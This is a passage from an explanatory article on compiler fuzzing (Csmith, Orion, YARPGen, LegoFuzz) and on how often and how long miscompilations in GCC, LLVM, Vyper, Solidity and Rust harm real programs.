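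For arithmetic, Csmith puts the check in the generated program. For division, it writes a call to a small function that returns `x` if `y` is zero and `x / y` otherwise. Similar functions guard against overflow.

Csmith can't predict the checksum either. With three or more compilers, the Utah group could compare the results by majority vote and suspect any compiler in the minority. They still examined the failing program by hand before reporting a bug. They never saw a vote without a clear winner, a majority that was wrong, or even two unrelated compilers that gave the same wrong answer. They think this is because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on the intermediate representation, and different compilers use very different ones.

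### Csmith's first three years

In three years the group reported more than 325 bugs to eleven compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial ones all did both within a few hours of testing. In CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, the wrong code came from parts that the proof did not cover. Developers routinely use several of the tested compilers to build safety-critical software.

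Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code and the rest made it crash. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off, so programmers could not have avoided them by giving up speed.

The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the condition that decides whether an optimisation may go ahead. One version of LLVM made this replacement:

```
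(x == 0) || (x < -3)   becomes   x < -3
```

The original condition is true when `x` is 0 or when `x` is less than −3. A compiler may drop the first test only if the second already covers it, and here it doesn't, because 0 is not less than −3. LLVM compared the two numbers but treated them as unsigned, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293. The check therefore passed, and the compiled program gave the wrong answer when `x` was 0.

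Csmith reached little compiler code that the existing tests had missed, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to reach more. GCC's own C tests ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that to 75.58%. Many of the bugs were therefore probably in code that the tests already ran. A line of a compiler can work in thousands of tests and still fail on an unusual combination of features. This would also explain why Csmith found the most distinct crashes with long programs, which averaged 81 kilobytes of source. The group estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

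### Changing only the code that never runs

Csmith has about 40,000 lines of code, most of which exist to keep the programs it generates valid. Le, Afshari and Su avoid most of that work in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014) by starting with a valid program. They run it on some input and record what it prints and which statements never run. Those statements can't have affected the output, so a tool can delete any of them and the program should still print the same thing on that input. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug.

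They call two such programs "equivalent modulo inputs". For programs P and Q and a set of inputs I, this means that

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

P and Q may behave quite differently on other inputs. The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so it must analyse the statements that don't run on the tested input along with those that do. Deleting a few of the unexecuted statements can change which optimisations it applies, even though the output on the tested input should stay the same.

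Their tool, Orion, deletes unused statements at random and makes about eight variants of each program. After test-case reduction, one of them came to ten lines. With clearer names, and with two of the loops written as `while`, it reads:

```
int x, i, enter, stop, over;
int main() {
  for (i = 4; i > -30; i--)
    while (enter)
      while (1) {
        over = x > 2147483647 - i;
        if (stop) break;
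      }
  return 0;
}
```

All five variables start at zero. The outer loop counts `i` down from 4 to −29. The middle loop runs only while `enter` is not zero, so its body, including the innermost loop, never runs. The program should finish at once and print nothing.

Orion had started from a Csmith program of 2,985 lines, which GCC compiled correctly. In that program, the innermost loop also contained statements that changed `i`. The recording showed that this loop never ran, so Orion deleted those statements. When GCC compiled the new version with optimisation, the program ran forever.

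With those statements gone, `2147483647 - i` had the same value on every pass through the inner loops, so GCC moved the subtraction into the outer loop to avoid repeating it. But the outer loop does run, and when `i` reaches −1 the result is 2,147,483,648, one more than an `int` can hold. GCC had introduced an overflow that the source program never performs. It then treated the overflow as undefined behaviour in the source and produced an endless loop.

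Another bug, which the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning", came from a program in GCC's own test suite. Every compiler tested had translated the original program correctly. It makes ten checks, all of which pass, and would abort if any failed. Orion removed the abort from five of them. This made the function containing the checks short enough for Clang to merge it into the code that called it. According to LLVM's developers, one optimisation pass then combined the handling of a three-byte record into a single four-byte load. Another pass treated that load as an illegal read past the end of the record and left out instructions that the program needed.

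In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. Of these, 95 were miscompilations, or nearly two-thirds, compared with a third of the bugs Csmith found. Yet all but four of their 195 reports started from Csmith programs, none of which had exposed a bug before Orion changed them. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code.

Ordinary software yielded fewer reportable bugs. The team tried Orion on open-source projects and saw many disagreements, but managed to shrink only one of the failing programs, a variant of the compression tool gzip that crashed GCC. Compiler developers will not look for a bug in a whole application, so the team did not report the other disagreements.

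### Aiming at particular optimisations

Csmith's arithmetic checks keep its programs valid, but wrapping every operation in a check removes the patterns that many optimisations look for. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that doesn't need these checks. YARPGen generates programs without loops and tracks the exact value of every variable as it goes, so it can detect that `a + b` would overflow and write `a - b` instead.

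YARPGen also steers its random choices towards patterns that compilers recognise. For example, LLVM has a rule that shortens `(x & ~y) | (x ^ y)` to `x ^ y`. These symbols stand for operations on individual bits, and a generator that picked evenly among all of C's operators would almost never produce this combination. YARPGen therefore restricts some stretches of a program to bitwise operators. It also repeats earlier expressions and favours numbers close to the largest that a variable can hold. It changes its probabilities for each program, so 85% of the variables in one might be single characters and 3% in the next. With this steering, LLVM applied the targeted kinds of optimisation 20% more often on average, and GCC 40% more often.

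In two years YARPGen found 221 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's C++ compiler, and 106 of them made the compiler generate wrong code. Eighteen of the GCC bugs were in its undefined-behaviour sanitizer, which programmers use to check whether a failure comes from their own code.

The same researchers then rebuilt YARPGen to generate loops. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023) explains that "we cannot find bugs in optimizations that we cannot trigger". For example, a compiler can merge two neighbouring loops if both run over the same range, but two random loops rarely do. The new YARPGen therefore sometimes generates a pair of loops with the same range and fills them with random code. It found 122 compiler bugs. In a talk on an earlier count, *YARPGen*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2022) reported that 40% of the bugs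 were wrong-code bugs.

### Why every fuzzer runs dry

Csmith, Orion and YARPGen are fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of random or altered inputs to make a program fail. A fuzzer finds many bugs in a compiler at first and later almost none, a pattern researchers call saturation. In July 2019 Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported running a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation, and wrote that LLVM had become "amazingly resistant".

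It would be good news if it meant that few bugs were left, but new fuzzers kept finding them:

| Fuzzer | Year of publication | New GCC bugs | New LLVM bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 2011 | 79 | 202 |
| Orion | 2014 | 79 | 68 |
| YARPGen, first version | 2020 | 83 | 62 |
| CsmithEdge (miscompilations only) | 2022 | 5 | 1 |
| YARPGen, second version | 2023 | 66 | 28 |
| LegoFuzz | 2025 | 18 | 40 |

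The teams tested for different lengths of time, so these counts don't measure how good each tool is. Some of the bugs were also new. GCC and LLVM change every day, and fewer than half of Orion's GCC bugs were also in the latest released version. But many were old enough that earlier fuzzers had had years to find them. The 2020 YARPGen paper concludes that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. In *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, Regehr blames "a hundred little choices", such as how long to make a function or where to put parentheses. Some of these choices affect which bugs a generator can find, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

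CsmithEdge tests this explanation fairly directly, because it is Csmith with a few rules loosened. In *CSMITHEDGE* (2022), Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson let Csmith generate programs that might have undefined behaviour, and removed its arithmetic checks where they made no difference to the program. If a program gave different results under two compilers, other tools checked it for undefined behaviour, and CsmithEdge discarded it if they found any. Over six months it found seven new miscompilations in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler. The team also ran ordinary Csmith on the same compilers and found no bugs.

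Six of the seven appeared only when the remaining arithmetic checks were macros, which the compiler pastes into the surrounding code, and not functions, which are Csmith's default. The two forms should mean the same thing. One of these bugs comes down to a single line:

```
x = (ONE || (y = 1)) % 8;
```

The symbol `||` means "or". If the left side is true, C requires the program to skip the right side. `ONE` is 1, which counts as true, so `y` should have stayed 0, but GCC's version set it to 1.

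### Language models as test writers

A language model trained on human code might avoid the recurring patterns of a hand-written generator. But early attempts used the model to write every test program, which was slow and often produced invalid C. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) reports that one such tool, Fuzz4All, produces about 16,000 valid C programs in 24 hours, while Csmith produces about a million programs a night, nearly all valid.

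Those two figures exaggerate a real gap. The million matches a 2019 remark by Regehr, who gave no details of the hardware. On one small virtual machine, Even-Mendoza and colleagues got only about 346 usable Csmith programs an hour, or 8,300 a day, including the time to check that each one finished. The programs' content may matter more than their number. Fuzz4All's programs average 18 lines, and only 37% are valid. An invalid program can still crash a compiler, but it can't reveal a miscompilation. According to Ni and Li, neither Fuzz4All nor WhiteFox, a similar tool, had found a miscompilation in GCC or LLVM.

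Their own tool, LegoFuzz, uses the model only once, to build a stock of parts. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, to rewrite about a million functions from open-source projects such as Linux. Each rewrite had to be a self-contained function that takes numbers and returns a number. LegoFuzz then ran the results on random inputs, kept only inputs that caused no undefined behaviour, and recorded the value of each expression during each run. This left 553,246 functions and cost $394 in model fees.

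To write a test, LegoFuzz joins these functions together without changing what they compute. Suppose that one function uses a variable `d`, which was 1 in the recorded run, and that another function, `func1`, returned 2 when given 1 and 0. If a variable `e` was 2 at that point, LegoFuzz can make this change:

```
before:  s.c = d;
after:   s.c = func1(d, e - 2) - 1;
```

Both lines store 1. But the compiler must now handle two functions that depend on each other, and after many such changes the program can be thousands of lines long. Joining the functions is essential, because they exposed no bugs when Ni and Li compiled them one at a time.

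LegoFuzz generated 10,000 programs in 193 seconds, while Fuzz4All took more than three hours. LegoFuzz led to 66 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations, one of them in GCC code that dates from 2006 or earlier. Eight of the reports duplicated ones that other people had filed. A better model would probably help, since functions from a specialised coding model exercised more of both compilers than GPT-4o-mini's did.

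### What comparison misses

Differential testing can't find a mistake that every compiler in the comparison makes. Such mistakes seem to be rare among unrelated compilers. The Utah group never saw two of them give the same wrong answer, and Regehr writes in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* that few programs cause errors in several compilers at once. But this evidence would not include a mistake that all the compilers shared, because they would not have disagreed.

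Comparing one compiler with itself at different optimisation levels is riskier, because every level can share the same bug. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. It returned 1 instead of 0 at every optimisation level, so a comparison would have needed a different compiler to expose the error. Some languages have only one compiler, such as Intel's ISPC, a language for running the same calculation on many numbers at once. The second version of YARPGen still found bugs that affected every mode of the ISPC compiler, because it works out the right answer while generating each program. But that answer changes when a reduction tool later shortens the program, so YARPGen's developers use both this method and comparison.

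Fuzzers also miss bugs in kinds of code they never generate. The 2011 version of Csmith generated no text strings, fractional numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, all of which are common in real programs. The first version of YARPGen generated no function calls. Some of these gaps are hard to close. For example, an optimisation may legitimately change the last digits of a calculation with fractions, so the same program can print different results when built with two correct compilers. An experimental version of YARPGen accepted small differences and kept its numbers between 0.5 and 1 to stop rounding errors from growing.

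Companies fill some of the gaps with specialised generators. *Practical fuzzing for C/C++ compilers*, an Arm talk (Stannard, 2024), lists one called cctest alongside Csmith and YARPGen. Stannard concentrates on support for new processors and on the parts of a compiler that go wrong most often, such as the rules for passing values between functions.

Programs that do several things at once are harder still to test. Differential testing needs a program with one correct output, but when two threads share data, the output can depend on which thread reaches the data first. Several outputs may then be correct, so a difference between two runs doesn't prove there is a compiler bug. Csmith, Orion and YARPGen avoid the problem by working with programs that give the same result every time. Ni and Li mention that Morisset and colleagues tried to go further by adding locks and atomic variables (variables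 that threads can safely share) to Csmith's programs to look for concurrency bugs.

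## How often does a miscompilation harm a real program?

Fuzzers have found hundreds of miscompilations in GCC and LLVM, but they did so with programs that nobody would write by hand, and people disagree about how much these bugs matter. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that audiences often raise the question after talks on compiler fuzzing. Sceptics argue that a mature compiler's own tests and its many users should expose any serious bug, leaving only minor ones for fuzzers. They also doubt that real programs contain the strange code combinations that a random generator produces. But some of the paper's reviewers regarded any miscompilation as a "ticking bomb", no matter how it was found.

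In *The Hidden Cost of Compiler Bugs*, Regehr suggests taking odd test programs seriously because he generally sees nothing to stop similar code from appearing in a large application. Programmers may not write such code, but the compiler can produce it when it expands macros, fills in known constants or, as with Parsa's JavaScript parser, merges one function into another.

### Forty-five bugs and 309 packages

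To measure the harm, Marcozzi and colleagues started with 1,033 LLVM bugs. Four families of fuzzers (Csmith, YARPGen, Orion with its successors, and an arithmetic tester called Orange) had found some of them. Alive, a tool that checks by proof whether small LLVM optimisations are correct, had found the rest. Of the 1,033 bugs, 234 were miscompilations that developers had fixed. The team excluded those that affected only very old versions or needed unusual settings, then randomly chose up to ten per tool. This gave 27 bugs from fuzzers and eight from Alive. For comparison, they added ten that users had reported after compiling their own programs.

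For each bug the team prepared three compilers: LLVM just before the fix, LLVM just after it, and a copy of the fixed version that printed warnings. One of the bugs came from an optimisation whose condition was too loose:

```
before:  if (Not.isPowerOf2())
after:   if (Not.isPowerOf2()
             && C->getValue().isPowerOf2()
             && Not != C->getValue())
```

The old compiler rewrote the program whenever one number was a power of two. The new one also requires a second number to be a power of two and to differ from the first. The third compiler printed one warning when it reached this code and another when only the old condition held, which is when the old compiler would have wrongly rewritten the program. For most bugs the team could not write such an exact condition, so the warnings for those bugs overstate how often the fault occurred.

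They then built 309 packages from Debian, a Linux distribution, with each set of compilers. The packages contain more than 10 million lines of C and C++ and include the Apache web server and the search tool Grep. All came with test suites, and none was in the collection that LLVM's developers use for testing. When the old and fixed compilers produced different binaries (the finished machine-code files) for a package, they ran the package's tests on both binaries.

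| | Found by fuzzers | Found by Alive | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 27 | 8 | 10 |
| Compiler reached the faulty code | 27 | 7 | 8 |
| Fault may have occurred | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| At least one binary changed | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| At least one package failed a test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of package builds with a changed binary | 6% | 7% | 2% |

Across 13,826 builds, two packages failed, or about one build in 7,000. One was zsh, a command shell. When zsh reads a list of option letters between two colons, it replaces the second colon with an end marker and loops through the letters until it reaches the marker. The loop restores the colon only if it finds an illegal letter. The faulty LLVM moved the restoring step ahead of the loop, which overwrote the marker, so zsh read past the last letter to the colon and rejected a valid command. The other was LevelDB, a database from Google,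 where a function could return just the directory instead of the file's full path.

The zsh bug came from a fuzzer, and fuzzer-found bugs did at least as much damage overall as user-reported ones. This surprised the team, because each user-reported bug had already affected somebody's program. Yet only two of the ten changed any of the 309 packages. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so the remaining ones are corner cases, whether fuzzers or users find them. If so, the study measures the risk left after years of testing and use, and an untested compiler could be much more dangerous.

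LLVM's developers could not predict the harm either. The bugs they had marked as release-blocking changed 0.8% of builds, while those marked "normal" changed 6%.

### What passing tests can show

When a package passes its tests, the two binaries may behave identically, or the tests may have missed the difference. In the 39 packages where Marcozzi and colleagues could measure coverage, the tests ran a median of 47% of the program's statements and a minimum of 2%. About 13% of the planned test runs did not happen because the testing software crashed.

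The team therefore repeated the experiment on SQLite, a widely used database whose free test suite runs more than 98% of its statements. One compiler bug caused a failure, which occurred in the test program, not in SQLite. The faulty LLVM had calculated the remainder of 232 divided by 78 as 254 instead of 76. LLVM's developers were already compiling SQLite as part of their own testing, but they ran only two small tests on the result and missed the bug.

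The team also read some of the machine code that had changed. Many of the changes were harmless, because developers who fix a compiler bug often switch off the optimisation in more cases than necessary. Most of the rest could cause a failure only in very unusual circumstances. For one bug, the team examined all 52 affected functions and concluded that none could make its program fail. The team could check the code by hand because comparing the binaries had already ruled out almost all of the roughly 200,000 functions in the packages.

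One failure in 7,000 builds is a small risk for any one program. But Debian has more than 30,000 packages and a compiler can contain many bugs at once, so some programs are probably affected at any time. The figures cover only one compiler on ordinary PC processors, and most of the bugs date from 2012 to 2016. Marcozzi and colleagues expected that less mature compilers might do more harm.

### Newer bugs in programs that guard money

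Nobody seems to have repeated the Debian experiment with a current version of LLVM. The closest study, *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026), applies the same method to newer bugs, using programs for zero-knowledge virtual machines. These machines run a program and produce a short mathematical proof that it ran correctly, so that other people can trust the result without running the program themselves. The proof covers the machine code, not the source, so if the compiler has miscompiled the program, the machine produces a valid proof of a wrong result. Blockchains rely on one of these machines, SP1, to secure more than $17 billion.

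Tan and colleagues collected 88 known miscompilations that a Rust program can trigger, 28 from Rust's bug tracker and 60 from LLVM's. Most LLVM reports give their example in intermediate representation, so the team had an AI agent look for Rust programs that would trigger the same bugs. It succeeded for 60 of 124, at a median cost of about $15 per attempt.

The team ran the 88 example programs on SP1 and on a second machine, Jolt. Forty-eight bugs produced a wrong output on SP1 and 46 on Jolt. Fifteen of the LLVM bugs did not change the compiled program on either machine, mostly because they depend on features these machines lack, such as hardware for fractional numbers.

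Those examples existed only to trigger the bugs. To find out whether software in use was affected, the team took 13 programs from ten popular SP1 projects, including Ethereum software. They built each program with a faulty and a corrected compiler for each of the 48 bugs that had worked on SP1. Of the 624 combinations, 552 could be built:

| Comparison of the two builds | Combinations |
|---|---|
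| Identical, byte for byte | 447 |
| Same instructions, different layout | 9 |
| Different instructions, same output on every input tried | 96 |

Identical files are much better evidence than passing tests, because no input can make them behave differently. The evidence for the 96 is weaker, since the team had between one and 83 inputs for each program. But most of these differences probably come from fixes that changed a lot of harmless code, as in the Debian study.

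Both studies found that known miscompilations rarely affect existing programs by accident, but this does not apply to code that an attacker has written to trigger one.

### A lock that left the door open

Vyper is a language for Ethereum contracts. On 30 July 2023, attackers used a bug in its compiler to empty several pools of cryptocurrency that people had deposited on the Curve exchange for others to trade against.

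The bug was in a defence against re-entrancy. When one Ethereum contract calls another, the first stops until the second has finished. The second can use the pause to call back into the first, whose records may be only half updated. Vyper programmers prevent this by putting a named lock on each function at risk. In outline, a pool's code looks like this:

```
@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...)

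@nonreentrant("lock")
def remove_liquidity(...)
```

Both functions name the same lock, so nobody should be able to make a deposit while a withdrawal is running. For this to work, the compiler must keep the lock in one place in the contract's storage. Versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 of the compiler stored a separate lock for each function, so the deposit function checked a lock that the withdrawal function had never closed. In the first theft, worth about $11 million, the attacker started a withdrawal and made a deposit before it had finished. The pool calculated the attacker's share from outdated records and credited far too much.

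Vyper's post-mortem traces the error to the fix for an earlier bug. In version 0.2.14, a lock could share its storage with another variable, and a user reported that tests of the lock failed. When the developers rewrote the code that assigns storage, they removed the lines that checked whether a lock of that name already had storage assigned. The new version came out on 21 July 2021, and none of Vyper's own tests covered entering one locked function from another.

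Version 0.3.1 corrected the fault four months later, but the developers did not recognise the danger. They noticed that the compiler reserved more storage than it needed and described this as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". They added the missing test but did not warn projects that had used the faulty versions. A contract on Ethereum keeps its compiled code permanently, so the existing contracts stayed vulnerable for another 20 months. The public vulnerability record from GCVE (2023) is dated 7 August 2023, a week after the thefts.

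In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) put the losses at $52 million, while Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* put them at more than $70 million. A sympathetic hacker returned some of the money.

Investigators found the cause by examining compiled code. According to Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* (2023), one of them asked how the attacker had entered the deposit function during a withdrawal. The group decompiled a contract, turning its machine code back into readable code, and saw that one function checked storage slot 0 and the other checked slot 2. They went from first suspicion to a list of vulnerable versions in two hours and four minutes, but attackers still beat them to one of the remaining pools by less than half an hour. Chen argues that a simple test of the lock would have caught the bug, so mathematical proof was not the only way to prevent the hack.

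Ordinary code could trigger this bug, which broke the lock in every contract where two functions shared one. The contracts would still have passed any test of normal use, because the lock matters only when somebody tries to get around it. To profit, an attacker also needed a contract that called outside code before updating its own records. Such special conditions make harm unlikely in a Debian package, but on a public blockchain anyone can inspect the compiled code, and attackers can make money by finding the contracts that meet them.

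Miscompilations also cause problems in large services when no attacker is involved. In 2025, one affected Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). The fault was in XLA, a compiler for Google's AI chips, and affected an operation that picks the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. Two other faults, neither in a compiler, were degrading Anthropic's models around the same time. Each fault had different symptoms, so users' complaints "didn't point to any single cause".

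### When the compiler is right and the program is unsafe

A compiler can also harm a program while following the language standard. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues studied security bugs that arise this way, in programs that are secure when compiled without optimisation but insecure when optimised. GCC's deletion of the overflow check in the 2007 dispute fits this description.

Another example comes from the Linux kernel. A function that had been working with secret data ended by erasing it:

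```
memset(&hash, 0, sizeof(hash));
```

This line fills the variable `hash` with zeros. The program never reads `hash` again, so the line has no effect on its results, and a compiler may delete it to save time. The C standard allows this because its rules about what a program computes don't cover what remains in memory. When the line is deleted, the secret stays in memory, where an attacker may be able to read it. Kernel developers switched to a special function, `memzero_explicit`, meant to survive optimisation. They have since had to repair it twice, once because of a new optimisation in GCC and once because of Clang.

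To find such cases, Xu and colleagues used keywords and report categories to select 4,827 candidates, of which 1,601 were reports to GCC or LLVM and 3,226 were changes to the Linux kernel. After about 1,500 hours of work they had confirmed 122 bugs of 48 types:

| What the compiler did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Removed code that security depended on | 60 |
| Introduced unsafe instructions | 25 |
| Left sensitive data where it should not be | 21 |
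| Changed the order of operations | 10 |
| Changed how long operations take | 5 |
| Exposed data through a side effect of the processor | 1 |

In their slides on the study, Xu and colleagues attribute 62% of the bugs to the assumption that a program never does anything with undefined behaviour. In one of the other bugs, a program checked whether a number was zero before dividing by it, and if so called an error function that never returns. GCC assumed that the function would return, and on one type of processor it moved the division ahead of the check. When the number was zero, the program crashed before reaching the check.

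About half of the 122 bugs could crash a program. A fifth could make it hang, another fifth could leak information, and the remaining tenth could let an attacker past a security check. Because the team searched for such bugs by keyword, these figures show what the bugs can do but not how common they are. Public bug trackers give little indication of how common they are, since compiler developers usually close such reports as invalid. Testing a compiler against the language standard cannot find these bugs because the compiler has not broken the standard, so finding them requires someone who knows what the programmer meant.

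Xu and colleagues also surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. Ninety per cent knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this could create security bugs. Of the 23 who had run into such a bug, more than half had spent over two hours on one or never solved it.

Switching optimisation off prevented only 68% of the cases the team could reproduce with GCC and 80% of those with Clang, and made benchmark programs take about three times as long to run.

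### Costs that outlast the bug

Most compiler bugs cause no theft or leak of secrets, but they do waste programmers' time. Regehr suspects that they act as a "hard-to-measure tax" on software development. When a program misbehaves, programmers add print statements and rearrange the code until the problem goes away, often without learning the cause. If the cause was a compiler bug, it remains for the next person to run into. If this is common, bug trackers omit much of the harm, but nobody can count bugs that go undiagnosed. One reader of Regehr's post could not remember ever tracing a fault to the compiler, and Regehr replied that many developers were probably in the same position.

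Programmers who do identify a compiler bug often work around it and then forget about it. Another reader once unified the build systems for Microsoft's Visual Studio and .NET. Many of their modules still had reduced optimisation or disabled features, and in 2003 some still targeted the 486, a processor from 1989. Each setting had been a workaround for a compiler bug that Microsoft's compiler team had long since fixed, but nobody had changed the settings back. Cleaning them up unexpectedly made the finished product faster.

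A third reader described a project that took six hours to build in full, where a bug stopped developers from recompiling only the files they had changed. They found a workaround after two years, but the reader suspected that people were so used to full builds by then that few went back to the quicker method.

Workarounds in public code show how this happens. He and Zhong, in *From Bug Reports to Workarounds*, read 219 changes on GitHub that cited a compiler bug report, a smaller set than Zhong's 644 but examined by hand. Wrong code was the problem in 23% of them. About 5% switched off an optimisation, and 15% silenced a warning, which can also hide genuine mistakes later. The developers of MuJS, a JavaScript interpreter, added these lines after GCC miscompiled their program:

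```
#if (__GNUC__ >= 6)
#pragma GCC optimize ("no-ipa-pure-const")
#endif
```

They turn off one optimisation in GCC 6 and every later version. The condition has no upper version limit, so it will keep applying to corrected compilers until somebody deletes it.

Regehr thinks it can be rational to leave such settings alone for a while, because a fixed bug may return and some people build software with very old compilers. Makers of embedded systems (computers built into other devices) often keep the same compiler for a product's whole life. They may never receive the fix, so they have to keep their workarounds.

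## How long do miscompilations stay hidden?

A manufacturer that never updates its compiler keeps even the bugs that everyone knows about. Developers who do update still get the bugs that nobody has found yet, and some of those are many years old. Published figures for the age of compiler bugs vary widely, partly because they measure three different intervals:

1. Introduction to discovery is the time during which nobody knows about the bug. This is its latency.
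2. Report to fix is the time that developers take to correct the bug once they know about it.
3. Introduction to fix is the whole time that the compiler contains the bug.

Only latency, the time between a bug's introduction and its discovery, shows how long the bug stayed hidden. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to work out when the mistake entered the code. The time from report to fix is much easier to measure, because bug trackers record when people open and close reports. Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 200 days for GCC and 111 for LLVM.

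The answer can vary greatly depending on which interval is measured. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) studied bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in hundreds of open-source projects of all sorts. The median bug existed for 324 days from introduction to fix, but the median time from detection to fix was two days. To date each bug's introduction, the researchers identified the change that fixed it, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had most likely caused it. They could do this for about 8,100 of 44,102 reports. An earlier study by Ding and Le Goues put the median time to detection at five days, but it relied on the service's own records and did not search the projects' histories.

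### Seven years in the Solidity compiler

Shastry measured the time from introduction to fix for Solidity compiler bugs found by SolSmith, a fuzzer that writes random Solidity programs. SolSmith tracks the type of each expression and the names available in each part of the program, so that the compiler will accept the result. It then compiles each program twice, with settings that differ in one respect. It tests the optimiser by comparing optimised code with unoptimised code, and the basic translation by comparing the output of Solidity's older code generator with that of a newer one that works through an intermediate representation.

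Both versions run on an Ethereum virtual machine from the same starting state. If they return different data, end with a different status or leave the blockchain in different states, a person investigates. SolSmith avoids programs whose results may legitimately differ, such as those that depend on which part of an expression runs first.

In more than three years, SolSmith found 25 miscompilations. Renting the computer cost a little under $15,000, or about $600 per miscompilation, not counting salaries. Shastry could identify the change that introduced the bug in 22 cases. The median time from introduction to fix was 134 days, but seven bugs lasted more than a year, including two that lasted about six and seven years (2,148 and 2,597 days).

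The 2,148-day bug had been in the compiler since its first release. It involved `keccak256(p, s)`, an instruction that computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the `s` bytes of memory that start at position `p`. With clearer names, the code that sets it off looks like this:

```
mstore(0, 0)
let whole := keccak256(0, 32)
let part := keccak256(0, 23)
same := eq(whole, part)
```

The program hashes 32 bytes, then hashes only the first 23 of them, and checks whether the two results are equal, which they should not be. But the optimiser saved each hash for reuse and rounded every length up to a multiple of 32. It therefore reused the first hash for the second request, and the program reported that the hashes were equal. The bug could appear only in programs that hashed one block of memory and then a slightly shorter block from the same position.

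Developers fixed 17 of the 25 miscompilations before any release contained them. The other eight reached users, and the project rated their severity and published alerts. A bug's age did not predict its severity, although eight bugs are too few to establish much. The project rated the two oldest medium and low. The highest rating, medium/high, went to a bug that affected only versions 0.8.13 to 0.8.16. The compiler deleted a write to permanent storage because a later write would replace it, even though the program might stop between the two.

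Nobody outside the project had reported any of the 25. Shastry concludes that if routine tests miss a miscompilation at first, they are unlikely to catch it later, so it stays hidden until a fuzzer or an affected user finds it.

### Rust programs that should not compile

Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, measured latency separately from repair time. They studied soundness bugs, which are as silent as miscompilations. They collected 30 cases from Rust's bug tracker, each with a posted program that the compiler should have rejected. They compiled each program with successive stable releases to find the first that wrongly accepted it, and used the report date as the discovery date.

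| Interval, in days | Bugs | Shortest | Median | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to discovery | 30 | 1 | 1,079 | 1,291 | 3,552 |
| Discovery to fix | 18 | 2 | 345 | 324 | 855 |

Bugs stayed hidden for three and a half years on average, about four times as long as developers took to fix a bug once it was found, counting only bugs that had been fixed. The longest-hidden bug went unnoticed for almost the whole period possible, from the first stable version of Rust in May 2015 to September 2025, when the team stopped collecting reports.

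One of the bugs concerns lifetimes, the labels with which Rust keeps track of how long a reference to a piece of data remains valid. In these two functions, `'a` stands for a period that may be short, and `'static` for the whole run of the program:

```
fn foo<'a>(v: &'a i32) -> [&'static i32; 1] { [v; 1] }  // rejected
fn bar<'a>(v: &'a i32) -> [&'static i32; 0] { [v; 0] }  // accepted
```

Both functions take a reference that may soon expire and are declared to return an array of references that never expire. The compiler rejects the array with one element but accepts the empty one. This is harmless because an empty array contains no references, but 11 of the 30 bugs could let a program misuse memory. According to Sim and colleagues, such bugs last because they often have no visible effect and depend on combinations of features that programmers rarely use. Seven of them appeared in the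 release that first made the necessary features generally available.

A bug that stays hidden for a long time also becomes harder to find by comparing compiler versions. The fuzzer RustSmith compiles programs with different versions of the Rust compiler and checks whether the results differ, but most of these bugs were present in several versions, which therefore produced the same results.

One bug in the sample has been public for about a decade, which is most of its life. In 2015 somebody reported that a program could get around the lifetime checks by storing a function in a variable. Sim and colleagues tried an example of the bug on version 1.93, the latest release when they checked, and the compiler still accepted it. Since people already knew about the bug, we can't learn much from its age about how well they search for bugs.

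### How far back the bugs go in GCC and LLVM

Nobody seems to have published a comparable set of dates for miscompilations in GCC or LLVM. Some fuzzing papers record which older releases fail on the same test program, and this gives a rough minimum age for each bug.

Ni and Li did this for the 66 bugs they reported with LegoFuzz. Seven affected versions of GCC older than GCC 12 (2022), and eight affected versions of LLVM older than LLVM 18 (2024). Most of the others were presumably newer. The oldest was a GCC miscompilation that came from a code change made in 2006 or earlier, so it went unnoticed for nearly two decades while researchers tested GCC with Csmith, Orion and YARPGen.

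A GCC maintainer was shocked that another tool, smtgcc, hadn't caught one of the long-hidden GCC miscompilations. The tool's developer replied that smtgcc needed support for `abort`, the function that stops a program, and that it would be fun to see if they found more "ancient bugs".

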